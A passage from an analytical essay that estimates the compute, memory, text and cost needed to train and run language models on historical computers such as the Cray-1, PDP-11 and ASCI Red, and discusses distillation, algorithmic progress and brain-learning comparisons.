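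The second premise is false for the Cray-1 and the 286, and doubtful for the Pentium II, if the program must hold a well-read person's knowledge in its weights. It remains open if the program must reason as well as a person but can look up facts on a disk. Nobody has built such a program at anything like this size, and the models closest in size score at or near chance on hard science questions.

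### When running is expensive

Recent small models are able partly because they write more, trying approaches and checking steps in text before they answer. Each token of this text takes as much computation as a token of the answer. Artificial Analysis found that the Alibaba models with 4 and 9 billion weights each wrote more than 200 million tokens during its tests. A Pentium II running a model with 120 million one-byte weights, at ten seconds a token, would need over 60 years to write that much. Some of the reduction in model size therefore comes from using more arithmetic in place of memory, and old computers have little memory and do arithmetic slowly.

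Models that work as agents for hours or days can use far more tokens. Suppose one writes a billion tokens to solve a single research problem. At ten seconds a token, the Pentium II would take more than 300 years. Even a model of only 2.5 million weights, running at five tokens a second, would take over six years. The first premise of the rescue argument, that running a model takes far less computing than training it, still holds. Recent models train on tens of trillions of tokens, so by the 3D rule a billion tokens of output takes a tiny fraction of the training compute. But a program that needs a billion tokens to solve a research problem would be too slow to be useful on an old computer, and solving hard problems is part of what McCarthy meant by human-level AI.

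Developers can reduce the memory and computing needed to run a model by training a smaller one for longer. Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model trained on each fact 100 times stores about 1 bit per weight, and one trained on each fact 1,000 times stores 2 bits. To store 100 million bits, a developer can therefore train 100 million weights with 100 exposures per fact or 50 million weights with 1,000. The smaller model needs half the memory and half the arithmetic per token. By the 6ND rule, its training takes five times as much computing, because it has half as many weights (N) and trains on ten times as many tokens (D). After 1,000 exposures, more training adds little because the model is about full.

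Liquid AI pushed this exchange very far with its model of 350 million weights, which it trained on 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 per weight. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two per weight. The small model needs a five-hundredth as much arithmetic per token as GPT-3, but its training took almost a fifth as much. The extra training makes sense for a company whose customers will run the model on millions of phones. Anyone who wanted the most capable program for a Pentium II would also have to train a small model on a very large amount of text, and would do nearly all the computing on some other machine.

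## What it would have cost to train these models at the time

Anyone training a model in the 1970s or 1990s could use a bigger computer than the one that would later run it, but was still limited to the computers of the time. Even the small ones could train a neural network if the task was simple enough.

### What old machines can train

*ATTN/11*, by the programmer dbrll, describes a transformer from 2026 that trains on a PDP-11/34A, a 1970s minicomputer. The network has 1,216 weights and learns to reverse eight-digit strings. This is a fair test for a transformer because it has to learn which position to copy from, and the digits give no clue. After 350 training steps, which took five and a half minutes, it reversed all ten test strings correctly.

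Careful programming made it this fast. dbrll estimated that a first version in Fortran would have needed 1,500 steps and 6.5 hours. Choosing by hand how strongly to correct each part of the network cut this to 600 steps and 2.5 hours. dbrll then rewrote the program in assembly language, with whole-number arithmetic and a lookup table for exponentials. The program also omits the running averages that the common training method stores, so it needs 8 bytes per weight instead of 16 and fits in 19 KB of memory.

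Each step uses one string, so the network saw only 2,800 digits. Training on them takes about 20 million operations by the 6ND rule, or 60,000 a second. dbrll first tested the arithmetic on a modern computer and had help from AI tools, so the experiment is evidence of what a PDP-11 could train, but not of when its owners would have learned how to do it.

In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues carried out a training run about three thousand times larger, teaching a network to read handwritten digits from American postcodes. Karpathy, who repeated the work in 2022, believes it was the first real-world use of a network trained end to end with a backward pass. The network had 9,760 weights and went through 7,291 small images 23 times, which took three days on a Sun workstation. The 2N rule underestimates the computation here because the network applies the same weights at many places in the picture.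 Reading one image takes about 64,000 multiplications and as many additions, so the whole run took roughly 6 × 10¹⁰ operations.

Karpathy's laptop did the same training in 90 seconds. He could not get the original images, so he used similar ones. His network misread 4.1% of the test digits, compared with 5.0% for the original network in 1989. With methods from the following three decades, he reduced the errors to 1.6%, and the finished network took no longer to read a digit. But these methods needed almost four times as much training, which would have taken nearly 12 days on the Sun. Karpathy concluded that if he had gone back to 1989, he would eventually have needed a bigger computer to improve the system further.

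The digit reader's training compute was typical of its time. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues estimated the training compute of well-known learning systems in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022). Their trend line for the 19 systems before 2010 starts at 3 × 10⁴ FLOP in 1952, doubles about every 21 months and ends at 2 × 10¹⁴. It passes through 6 × 10¹⁰ in 1989. These were small amounts even then. ASCI Red, the fastest supercomputer of 1997, could have done 2 × 10¹⁴ operations in three minutes.

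### Four training bills

The models that programmers have run on 1990s PCs took far more than that to train. The list gives the training compute of three of them, and of GPT-2 for comparison.

- **The story model with 260,000 weights** took about 10¹⁶ FLOP. Karpathy's published settings specify 100,000 steps of 65,536 tokens each, or 6.6 billion tokens.
- **The story model with 15 million weights** took about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, if Karpathy used the default settings of his training program, which add up to 13 billion tokens. The story collection has only about half a billion tokens, so the model went through it more than 25 times.
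- **GPT-2**, which OpenAI announced in 2019, has 1.5 billion weights and took about 10²¹ FLOP. OpenAI did not publish the figure. The blogger dynomight collected four estimates, from 1.9 × 10²⁰ to 2.5 × 10²¹, and settled on a round number between them.
- **Llama 3.2 1B** took about 6.6 × 10²² FLOP. It has 1.23 billion weights, and Meta trained it on up to 9 trillion tokens.

The table shows how long each run would have taken on the best supercomputer at each of three dates. For 1986 that is the Cray-2, with a peak of 1.9 × 10⁹ FLOP/s and 2 GB of memory. The last two columns show how long it would have taken every general-purpose computer in the world working together. Martin Hilbert and Priscila López estimated in *Science* in 2011 that these computers could carry out 3 × 10¹⁴ instructions a second in 1986. Their figures for 1993 and 2000 imply about 5 × 10¹⁶ in 1997. Counting each instruction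 as a FLOP overstates the old machines' speed.

| Model | Cray-1 (1976) | Cray-2 (1986) | ASCI Red (1997) | All computers, 1986 | All computers, 1997 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, 260,000 weights | 2 years | 2 months | 3 hours | 33 seconds | under a second |
| Stories, 15 million | 240 years | 20 years | 13 days | 1 hour | 24 seconds |
| GPT-2 | 200,000 years | 17,000 years | 29 years | 39 days | 6 hours |
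| Llama 3.2 1B | 13 million years | 1.1 million years | 1,900 years | 7 years | 2 weeks |

All the times are too short, because the Cray figures assume peak speed and the ASCI Red figures assume its Linpack speed, and a real training program might reach a third of either. Some of the models also would not have fit in some of the machines' memory. At 16 bytes per weight, training the 15-million-weight model takes 240 MB, thirty times what a Cray-1 had, and training GPT-2 takes 24 GB, twelve times what a Cray-2 had. The smallest story model needs about 4 MB.

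A Cray-1 could therefore have trained the smallest story model within the ten-year limit for production adequacy, even at a third of its peak speed. Training the 15-million-weight model would have been infeasible in 1976, would have taken several Cray-2s a decade in 1986, and would have been easy in 1997. A much shorter run in 1986 would have produced a worse model.

A project that started training GPT-2 on ASCI Red in 1997 would have been little more than a quarter finished in 2005. By then IBM had built BlueGene/L for a nuclear weapons laboratory, and dynomight calculates that it could have trained GPT-2 in 41 days. This calculation uses the computer's Linpack speed, and the four estimates of GPT-2's training compute give a range of 8 to 103 days. Each of BlueGene/L's 65,536 nodes had only half a gigabyte of memory, so programmers would have had to split the model across about fifty nodes,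 and passing results between them would have slowed the training. Even if it ran five times slower, it would have finished in seven months. According to dynomight, nobody tried because nobody knew how good the result would be, which is a reason the model wasn't discovered earlier rather than a limit on the computers' ability to produce it.

Llama 3.2 1B has the largest gap between the time needed to run the model and the time needed to train it. EXO Labs estimated that its Pentium II PC would generate a token in under two minutes. At the speed it reached, the same PC would need about 85 million years to train the model.

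Even a model small enough for that PC's memory would have taken a lot of computation to train. Suppose someone in 1997 wanted the best possible model with 120 million one-byte weights and trained it as heavily as Liquid AI trained its 350-million-weight model, on 80,000 tokens per weight. The training would have taken 7 × 10²¹ FLOP, or 200 years on ASCI Red. Nobody knows whether any amount of training would make a model of that size as capable as a person, but trying would have required computation on this scale.

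### A language model on a 1982 Cray

In June 2025, users of the forum Hacker News argued about whether people could have had language models in the 1980s. One user, rahen, wrote that a Cray X-MP from 1982 could easily have run a model with 200,000 to 300,000 weights, and cited EXO Labs' Pentium II as proof that such a small model works. In rahen's view, ideas rather than hardware had limited AI.

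A user called alganet replied that somebody has to train a model before anyone can run it, and tried to estimate what training would have required in 1997. Meta used 1.3 million processor-hours to train Llama 3 8B, equivalent to running about 150 processors for a year. With 80 GB each, those processors have 12 TB of memory, 750 times the 16 GB that the finished model needs. alganet multiplied the Pentium II's 128 MB by 750 and concluded that training a 300,000-weight model would have required about 100 GB of memory for a year.

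Training a model with 300,000 weights takes about 5 MB of memory, plus some space for intermediate results. The weights themselves fill about 1.2 MB at four bytes each. An estimate scaled from the combined memory of Meta's processors is wrong by a factor of about 20,000, because Meta used many processors to finish sooner and because 128 MB is the size of the PC's memory, not the model's. By the 6ND rule, training Karpathy's 260,000-weight model takes 10¹⁶ FLOP. The X-MP of 1982 had two processors and a peak of about 4 × 10⁸ FLOP/s, so it could have trained that model in about ten months. The Pentium II would have needed 16 years, but a laboratory could have split the work among 30 such PCs and finished in well under a year.

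So rahen was right that computers of the 1980s could both run and train such a model. The uses rahen suggested, such as completing code and summarising documentation, are much less plausible. Another user, adwn, thought that even basic understanding of text takes a thousand times as many weights, and quoted a line the small model had written on the Pentium II: "I lost my broken broke in my cold rock." The TinyStories experiments suggest that a factor of a thousand is too high for simple stories, since a model with 33 million weights can keep track of the characters, but it is reasonable for summarising documents.

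A third user, fentonc, considered running a much bigger model. The later four-processor X-MP could have 4 GB of fast external storage, enough for a model with 7 billion half-byte weights, and fentonc expected "a token every couple seconds". The Cray could read the weights once in that time, at 2 GB a second, but the arithmetic would take much longer. By the 2N rule, each token needs 1.4 × 10¹⁰ operations, which would take about 17 seconds at the 800 million operations a second that fentonc assumed. A 100-token answer would then take about half an hour, while training the model on the same machine would have taken tens of millions of years.

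rahen also pointed to LeNet-5, a later digit reader by LeCun's group, as a network trained on a mere workstation. alganet answered with a sentence from the group's own paper. In 1989 a network as complex as LeNet-5 would have taken several weeks to train and more data than the researchers had, and it "was therefore not even considered". The ten years allowed in the definition of production adequacy is far more patience than these researchers had. A machine could be adequate by that definition and still too slow for anyone to want to use it.

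### The teacher's share of the bill

The four costs leave out any computing done by other models. Many of today's small models learn by distillation, in which a small model (the student) learns to imitate a larger one (the teacher).

Let *q(a)* be the probability that the student gives to token *a* as the next one. In ordinary training its loss, which is the number that training tries to reduce, is

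loss = −log *q*(the token that actually came next)

In distillation the developer runs the same passage through the teacher as well. The teacher also gives a probability *p(a)* to every possible token, and the student's loss becomes

loss = −Σ *p(a)* log *q(a)*, summed over all tokens *a*

The loss is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The backward pass then adjusts the student's weights and leaves the teacher's alone.

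For example, suppose the text is "She poured the tea into a" and the next word is "cup". The teacher gives "cup" 70%, "mug" 20% and "pot" 10%, while the student gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. Ordinary training raises the student's probability for "cup" but doesn't show it which of the other two words is better. Distillation raises both "cup" and "mug" and lowers "pot", so the student also learns that "mug" is a plausible next word, even though it doesn't appear in the text. The student's distillation loss is 1.04, using natural logarithms, and would fall to 0.80 if it matched the teacher exactly.

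Developers sometimes divide both models' raw scores by a number called the temperature before turning them into probabilities. A temperature above 1 makes unlikely tokens count for more. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) got the best student models in *Distillation Scaling Laws* with a temperature of 1, which leaves the formula above unchanged.

Busbridge and colleagues also set out what distillation costs. With the 2N rule for a forward pass, their formula is roughly

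total FLOP = 6*N*ₛ*D*ₛ + 2*N*ₜ*D*ₛ + 6*N*ₜ*D*ₜ

Here *N*ₛ and *N*ₜ are the numbers of weights in the student and the teacher, *D*ₛ is the number of tokens the student learns from, and *D*ₜ is the number the teacher learned from. The three terms are for training the student, running the teacher on the student's text, and training the teacher. A developer who already has a teacher can ignore the last term. One who saves the teacher's probabilities and reuses them for many students can nearly ignore the middle term too.

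To find out when distillation is worth the computing it requires, Busbridge and colleagues trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion weights on up to 512 billion tokens. They compared each student with a model of the same size trained the ordinary way, on text alone. Distillation gave better results for the same computing if the student's training was fairly short and a suitable teacher already existed or would have other uses. Given enough text and computing, ordinary training always caught up. If the developer had to train a teacher for a single student, ordinary training was better for every amount of computing. A stronger teacher helped only up to a point, beyond which the student could no longer imitate it well and got worse.

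This result implies that distillation would not have made a small model cheaper in 1997. No teacher existed then, so the project would have had to pay for all three terms, and it would have done better to train the small model directly. The result also means that the cost of a small model need not include the cost of a teacher. If direct training can reach the same quality with more text and computing, the small model costs only as much as the cheaper of the two methods.

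According to Meta's description of Llama 3.2 1B, the company started from a cut-down copy of a model with 8 billion weights and used the probabilities of that model and of one with 70 billion weights as training targets. Meta had trained both larger models on about 15 trillion tokens, which by the 6ND rule took about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, a hundred times as much as training the small model. ASCI Red would have needed 200,000 years to train the larger models, compared with 1,900 for the small one. Running both larger models over all 9 trillion of the small model's tokens would have added another 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta had already made the larger models for other customers, but anyone using this method in 1997 would have had to train them first.

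The story models also depend on larger models, but they learned from the larger models' text rather than their probabilities. Eldan and Li had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write the stories. OpenAI has not published the sizes of these two models, but if they needed as much computing per token as GPT-3, writing half a billion tokens took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or about 150 times as much as training the 15-million-weight model. ASCI Red would have needed 9,000 years to train GPT-3 and then five years to write the stories.

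People could instead have written the two million stories, which use the vocabulary of a three-year-old. Half a billion tokens is about 375 million words. Someone who writes 2,000 words a day for 250 days a year would need 750 years, so 750 people could have finished in one year. That is a quarter of the labour Turing thought might be enough to write a thinking program by hand. A government could have paid for it in 1976.

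### Enough text to learn from

The text for other models would have had to come from what people had already written, and until the 1990s computers held little of it. The Brown Corpus, released in 1964 and used by linguists for decades, has a million words. The British National Corpus, finished in 1994, has 100 million, about a quarter as many as the children's stories. In the late 1980s IBM built a translation program called Candide from the records of the Canadian parliament. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* describes those records as just large enough for simple statistics on short runs of words.

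OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 GB of text, or about 7 billion words. The web already had enough text for this in 2005, though one of dynomight's readers doubted it. In 2006 Google published counts of word sequences taken from about a trillion words of public web pages, more than a hundred times as many words as GPT-2 was trained on. Nobody could have collected the same text in 2005, because OpenAI chose web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well, and Reddit only began that year. Without Reddit's ratings, it would have been harder to separate good pages from bad ones.

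Obtaining the text for GPT-2 would have been a smaller obstacle than the computing, which would have taken 200,000 years on a Cray-1. Before the web, a project could have paid typists to copy the text from books. Seven billion words is about 90,000 books, and large libraries had many times that number. At 50 words a minute for 1,500 hours a year, a typist copies 4.5 million words a year, so about 160 typists could have copied the whole collection in ten years. Storing the 40 GB of text would have been awkward but possible, taking about 126 IBM 3350s, large disk drives from 1975 that held 317 MB each.

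Typists could not have produced the nine trillion tokens of text used to train Llama 3.2 1B, which would have taken 1.5 million typist-years. The text is also nearly seven times as long as the trillion words that Google had counted in 2006. MIT FutureTech argues that text on this scale depends on hardware as well, because hundreds of millions of people had to own cheap computers before they could write the web, and programs that read printed books reliably are themselves trained models. If that is right, the shortage of text was partly a shortage of computing in people's homes and offices, which no laboratory could have fixed by buying a bigger machine.

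### The price of a frontier model

The research group MIT FutureTech worked out what it would have cost at earlier dates to train a model like Anthropic's Claude Opus. It assumed that training takes 10²⁶ FLOP and ignored the cost of text and ideas. The last column gives costs in dollars of about 2026, but the costs of building ENIAC and Titan are not adjusted for inflation.

| Machine | Assumptions | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP |
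|---|---|---|
| ENIAC, 1946 | 500 FLOP/s without a break for nine years; $487,000 to build; 150 kW of power | $9 billion trillion |
| Titan, 2012 | 25% of a peak of 2.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for seven years; $97 million to build and upgrade; 8,200 kW | $12 billion |
| Nvidia H100 processors, 2026 | 40% of a peak of 9.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s; rent of $1.50 an hour | $105 million |

Each estimate is the cost of the machine and its electricity divided by the operations it performs in its lifetime, or the hourly rent divided by the operations in an hour, multiplied by 10²⁶. ENIAC cost about $720,000 to build and power, in the money of the time, and at 500 FLOP/s it would perform 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations in nine years. Adjusted for inflation, that is about a hundredth of a cent per operation. The resulting total agrees with MIT FutureTech's, as do those for Titan and the H100. The article's only error is in comparing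 the totals. It says the cost fell 719 trillion-fold from 1946 to 2012, but the fall is 719 billion-fold by its own figures.

The comparison is rough. ENIAC broke down often, which raised its real cost per operation. It also worked with ten-digit numbers, while the H100 speed is for much less precise 16-bit numbers, so the three machines' operations are not quite equivalent. ENIAC could hold only twenty numbers in its electronic memory, so no quantity of ENIACs could have trained a modern network in practice. These problems matter little when the cost is 70 million times what the world economy produces in a year.

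The figure of 10²⁶ is probably too high for most current models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes a further remark that many used "considerably less", and reports that Anthropic has since confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning. A reader of that post noted that the largest Claude models may still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

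The costs in the table are proportional to training compute. If a model like Claude Opus took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, training it would cost about $32 million on rented H100s and $3.6 billion on Titans, which a large company could have afforded in 2012. On ENIAC, it would still cost more than 20 million times the world's yearly output. So the correction changes how early a rich buyer could have trained such a model, but only within the last twenty years or so.

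The price of training the 15-million-weight story model fell in the same way, on a more ordinary scale. At MIT FutureTech's rates, training it on ENIAC would have cost about $100 trillion, roughly the world's annual economic output. It would have cost $145 on Titan, and it costs about $1.30 on a rented H100.

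## Whether better learning methods could make training cheap enough

These prices assume today's training methods. McCarthy expected the need for heavy computation to shrink as understanding grew, and if the right method needed only a trillionth of the arithmetic, a Cray-1 could train a frontier model in about a week. A better method could also undermine the first premise of the rescue argument, that running a model takes far less computing than training it. By the 3D rule, training a model takes as much computing as using it to write three times as much text as it was trained on. A method that gets the same ability from fewer weights reduces the computing for both training and running and leaves their ratio unchanged, while one that learns from less text brings the two closer.

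### How fast the cost of training falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 tests. They then described each model by the formula

capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability rises with more computing, and *b* is the quality of the methods and data. Comparing models of different sizes that Meta had trained in the same way gave an average *k* of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Getting the same rise from computing alone would have taken about six times as much computing, since e^(0.297/0.168) is about six. The training compute needed for a given capability therefore fell to about a sixth each year.

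That figure is very uncertain. The yearly reduction could be anywhere from none to 50-fold, depending on which of Meta's three model families *k* comes from. Ho and colleagues got a reduction of about ninefold when they followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable ones.

Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, also wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress had been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, credited better algorithms with much of the recent gain, according to *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026) in the Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報. He said that more efficient training lets a model reach a higher level with the same amount of computing or less.

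If better learning methods kept cutting the compute needed for training sixfold a year, by 2042 one of the faster PDP-11s could train a 2026 frontier model in a year. A 1 MIPS computer like this executes 3.2 × 10¹³ instructions in a year. If each counts as one FLOP, which is generous, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to shrink by 12.5 orders of magnitude to fit in that year. A sixfold reduction is 0.78 orders of magnitude, so this would take 16 years.

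This is not a reliable forecast, because the same arithmetic would reduce the training run to a single operation by about 2060. Memory would become the limit long before then. The largest PDP-11 had 4 MB, which is too little to hold a frontier model's knowledge, whatever the training method. By the 6ND rule, a model with four million weights could also be trained on only about 1.3 million tokens in the year, roughly ten novels. The rate comes from models trained with vastly more computing than that, and Ho and colleagues had to assume that it is the same at every scale because they lacked the data to check.

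### Gains that only large computers can use

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training their own models. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), had estimated that training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. It had looked for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible, but it relied on fitting curves to published models.

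They started with a small modern transformer and undid its improvements one at a time, measuring how much more computing it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements had each saved less than half the computing. Together, they and the switch from the LSTM to the transformer made training 7.9 times more efficient. The LSTM is an older network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and models that use only some of their weights raises the total to about 76, which is still nearly 300 times smaller than 22,000.

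To look for the rest, they trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million weights and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and compared how fast each improved with more compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending the two curves to the training runs of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times. The table breaks down the gain they calculated for a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, typical of notable models in 2023.

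| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× |
| Better balance between weights and training text | 3.7× |
| All the improvements that work equally well at any scale | 2.6× |
| Total | about 3,360× |

The second row shows a correction made in 2022. Developers had followed a rule from Kaplan's 2020 paper that led them to train large models on too little text, and this mistake wasted more compute as models grew.

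At 10¹⁶ FLOP, by contrast, the gain over a decade is perhaps 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware gain that Moore's law would bring. The gain at this scale is the relevant one for old computers, since a Cray-1 at peak speed does 5 × 10¹⁵ operations in a year. If the compute needed for small training runs keeps falling 20-fold every decade, reducing it by a factor of 10^12.5 takes about 96 years instead of 16. The story models are already transformers, so the computing time they would have needed on a Cray-1 reflects any savings from the switch from LSTMs at that size.

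The large figures depend on a long extrapolation, from models with at most 29 million weights to runs of 10²² FLOP. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that researchers have spent years tuning transformers and much less time tuning LSTMs at these sizes, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. When they varied the difference between the two curves by 25% in either direction, the changes in the first two rows still accounted for most of the progress. The small-scale figure is safer to rely on because it needs much less extrapolation.

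Scale also distorts the yearly rates. Suppose developers had switched to transformers in 2018 and then only built bigger ones. Byrnes points out in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that a comparison with LSTMs would show steady algorithmic progress for years, although nobody had improved the algorithm. In a similar case from Gundlach and colleagues, a series of ever larger models of one modern design shows algorithmic progress of about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs and none when compared with ordinary transformers. Byrnes guesses that, apart from the transformer itself and the 2022 correction, better learning algorithms have made training perhaps ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. He relies heavily on Gundlach and colleagues, so his estimate is hardly independent support.

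Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, suggests a fairer way to measure progress in training methods. A company would train a model with this year's methods on last year's amount of computing, then estimate how much computing last year's methods would have needed to match it. Davidson expects the correction to be small when the two runs are a year apart. But a year on a Cray-1 and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP differ by ten orders of magnitude, and some methods may even do harm at the smaller scale.

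Economists who write about automated AI research usually model capability as *C* = *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is the training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) instead considers an extreme case, *C* = min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, in which better algorithms stop helping once *A* exceeds *T*. Under this formula, a laboratory in 1976 that knew the methods of 2026 could benefit from them only up to the limit set by its small *T*.

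The same paper also offers an explanation that supports McCarthy's view. Researchers may have found methods suited to large computers because they had large computers and expected larger ones. If hardware had stopped improving in 1976, they would have spent fifty years looking for methods that suit a Cray-1, and nobody knows what they would have found. The little evidence available suggests modest gains. By carefully tuning a transformer for the PDP-11, dbrll cut the number of training steps to about a quarter, but that was one person's work on one toy problem.

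### GPT-2 for $73

A recent reproduction of GPT-2's abilities shows roughly how much new methods save at a moderate scale. Karpathy's program nanochat takes three hours on eight H100 processors, at a cost of $73, to train a model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Karpathy estimates that OpenAI paid about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving might combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from better use of the processors and 8 from better training text.

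If the processors run at 40% of their peak, nanochat's training takes about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a thirtieth of what GPT-2 took. At its Linpack speed, ASCI Red could have done that in a year, compared with 29 years for GPT-2's original training. With the methods and text of 2026, a laboratory could therefore have produced a model of GPT-2's level as early as 1997, rather than 2005. The same run would still have taken a Cray-2 almost 600 years.

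The text is a serious problem for the 1997 project, because it accounts for the largest part of the saving and nobody could have bought it then. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had recommended, while nanochat uses educational pages that an automatic filter picked from a far larger collection. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), Patel and Han used small training runs to compare the effect of changing the model design from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, a recent open model, with the effect of replacing GPT-2's kind of text with the best open collections of 2025. They write that a naive reading of their result is that most of the progress from 2019 to 2024 came from better text and that work on the models mattered much less. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also says that most of the progress may have come from data, and warns that some estimates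 of the speed of progress could be wrong by almost a factor of ten.

Such filters take computation too. For UltraFineWeb, one of the collections Patel and Han describe, developers train a separate program to predict which pages will improve a model. The apparent saving in training computation therefore depends partly on other models that somebody had to train first.

### A learner that takes twenty years

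The methods considered so far all train networks on text in much the same way. People learn differently and with little computation. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes notes that raising a newborn to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes about 20 times as much computation as a year of the engineer's work, because the brain does about as much computation each year while it learns as while it works.

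Byrnes compares this with a ratio of several hundred million for AI, which comes from Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated that whoever trains the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. In a newer essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a very powerful model could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. If training lasts three months, running copies on the same machines for three months would give 2.5 to 25 million years of work at human speed for every million copies.

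Both figures were projections for systems that did not yet exist, and Karnofsky's looks too high for current models. If each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, 300 million years of work comes to about 10³⁰ FLOP, ten thousand times the 10²⁶ FLOP that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below. The 3D rule gives ratios for existing models. Training GPT-3 took as much compute as about 2,800 years of writing at ten tokens a second, and training Liquid AI's 350-million-weight model took as much as about 270,000 years. So the ratio for brains is lower than for language models by a factor of roughly a hundred to ten thousand, which is large but much smaller than the factor of ten million or so that worried Byrnes.

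According to Byrnes, Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, explains the gap by describing a person as a very large model that stops training very early. Developers have found that a network of a given size makes the best use of computing if it trains on a matching amount of data. For a network as large as the brain, that amount would take millions of years to experience. Early humans died of hunger, disease or violence long before then, so on this view learning for that long would have brought no evolutionary advantage.

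A rough calculation gives the same order of magnitude. The 2022 rule is about 20 training tokens per weight. If each of the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses counts as a weight and each 0.3-second thought counts as a token, training a brain by this rule would take 19 million years.

Byrnes thinks Shulman's explanation is probably partly true but doubts that it is the main one. He thinks the brain's memory is much too small for it. With his upper limit of 100 GB and the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured, the calculation above gives about 76,000 years instead of 19 million, which is still far longer than a human life. He also doubts the explanation because people plateau in skills, whereas a learner so far from its limit should presumably keep improving with practice, though he admits that ageing makes this evidence hard to interpret. Finally, he sees little reason for a rule about transformers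 to hold for the cortex, which he thinks learns quite differently.

If Shulman is right, the brain needs less training because it is enormous, so its way of learning is of little use to someone with a 286, which has no room for a model that large. Liquid AI did the opposite, using extra training to get a model small enough for a phone. If Byrnes is right, a better learning algorithm explains most of the gap, and a small machine might be able to use it. Byrnes thinks that if an estimate of the hardware AI needs is too low, the most likely reason is that researchers might miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with scale. McCarthy made much the same point about chess.

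### Whether evolution counts as training

The ratio of 20 leaves out the time it took to evolve a brain that can learn so much in 20 years. Some people compare evolution to a training run over millions of lifetimes, which would make a newborn a mostly trained model and childhood only the last stage of training.

Ajeya Cotra, whose report on "biological anchors" Karnofsky used for his ratio, estimated that all animals' nervous systems since the first neurons have performed about 10⁴¹ FLOP. BlueGene/L would take about 10¹⁹ years to do that much computation. But most of those animals were worms and other small creatures whose lives did little to produce human intelligence, and Turing expected an experimenter to be faster than evolution. Developers have since trained very capable models with 10²⁶ FLOP or less, so copying evolution step by step is unnecessary, although those models learned from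 text written by humans, whose brains evolution had produced.

How much evolution matters here depends on what newborns inherit from it. Production adequacy assumes that people already know the right method. If newborns inherit a learning method that programmers could write down, the work of finding it is part of discovery and doesn't have to be repeated to train another learner. If they inherit many detailed settings that no programmer could work out, those settings are like weights, and a project would have to find them by computation.

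The human genome limits how many such settings there can be. It has about 3 billion letters at 2 bits each, or 750 MB, about what a CD-ROM holds, and only part of it concerns the brain. That is far too little to specify 10¹⁴ synapses one by one, so most of their settings must come from simple rules, chance or learning. But even part of the genome can hold a large program, and a short string can take an enormous amount of work to find, as Bennett's measure of depth allows for.

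Byrnes mostly rejects the comparison with a long training run. He thinks evolution supplied some finely adjusted details, such as the layout of the network and how fast its parts learn, but perhaps no more than a small team of programmers could work out by trial and error. Nobody has built a learner of this kind, so the estimate is untested. If he is wrong, a ratio of 20 is far too low for anyone who starts from scratch.

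### A lifetime of learning on old machines

His upper estimate for matching the brain is 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. If he is right and somebody has written the learning program, twenty years of learning (6.3 × 10⁸ seconds) would take about 6 × 10²² FLOP. Meta used almost exactly that much compute to train Llama 3.2 1B, not counting its teacher models, but Llama 3.2 1B is nowhere near as capable as an engineer.

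Byrnes considers 10¹⁴ very conservative. He compares simulating every neuron to multiplying two numbers by simulating each transistor of a pocket calculator, and suggests that a program using the brain's methods directly might need about a hundred times less computation. The table shows how long twenty years of learning would take at his upper estimate and at three lower ones, assuming the Cray-1 runs at its peak speed and the other machines at their Linpack speeds.

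| Needed to run at human speed | Cray-1 (1976) | ASCI Red (1997) | BlueGene/L (2005) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | 12.5 million years | 1,800 years | 7 years |
| 10¹² FLOP/s | 125,000 years | 18 years | 26 days |
| 10¹⁰ FLOP/s | 1,250 years | 2 months | 6 hours |
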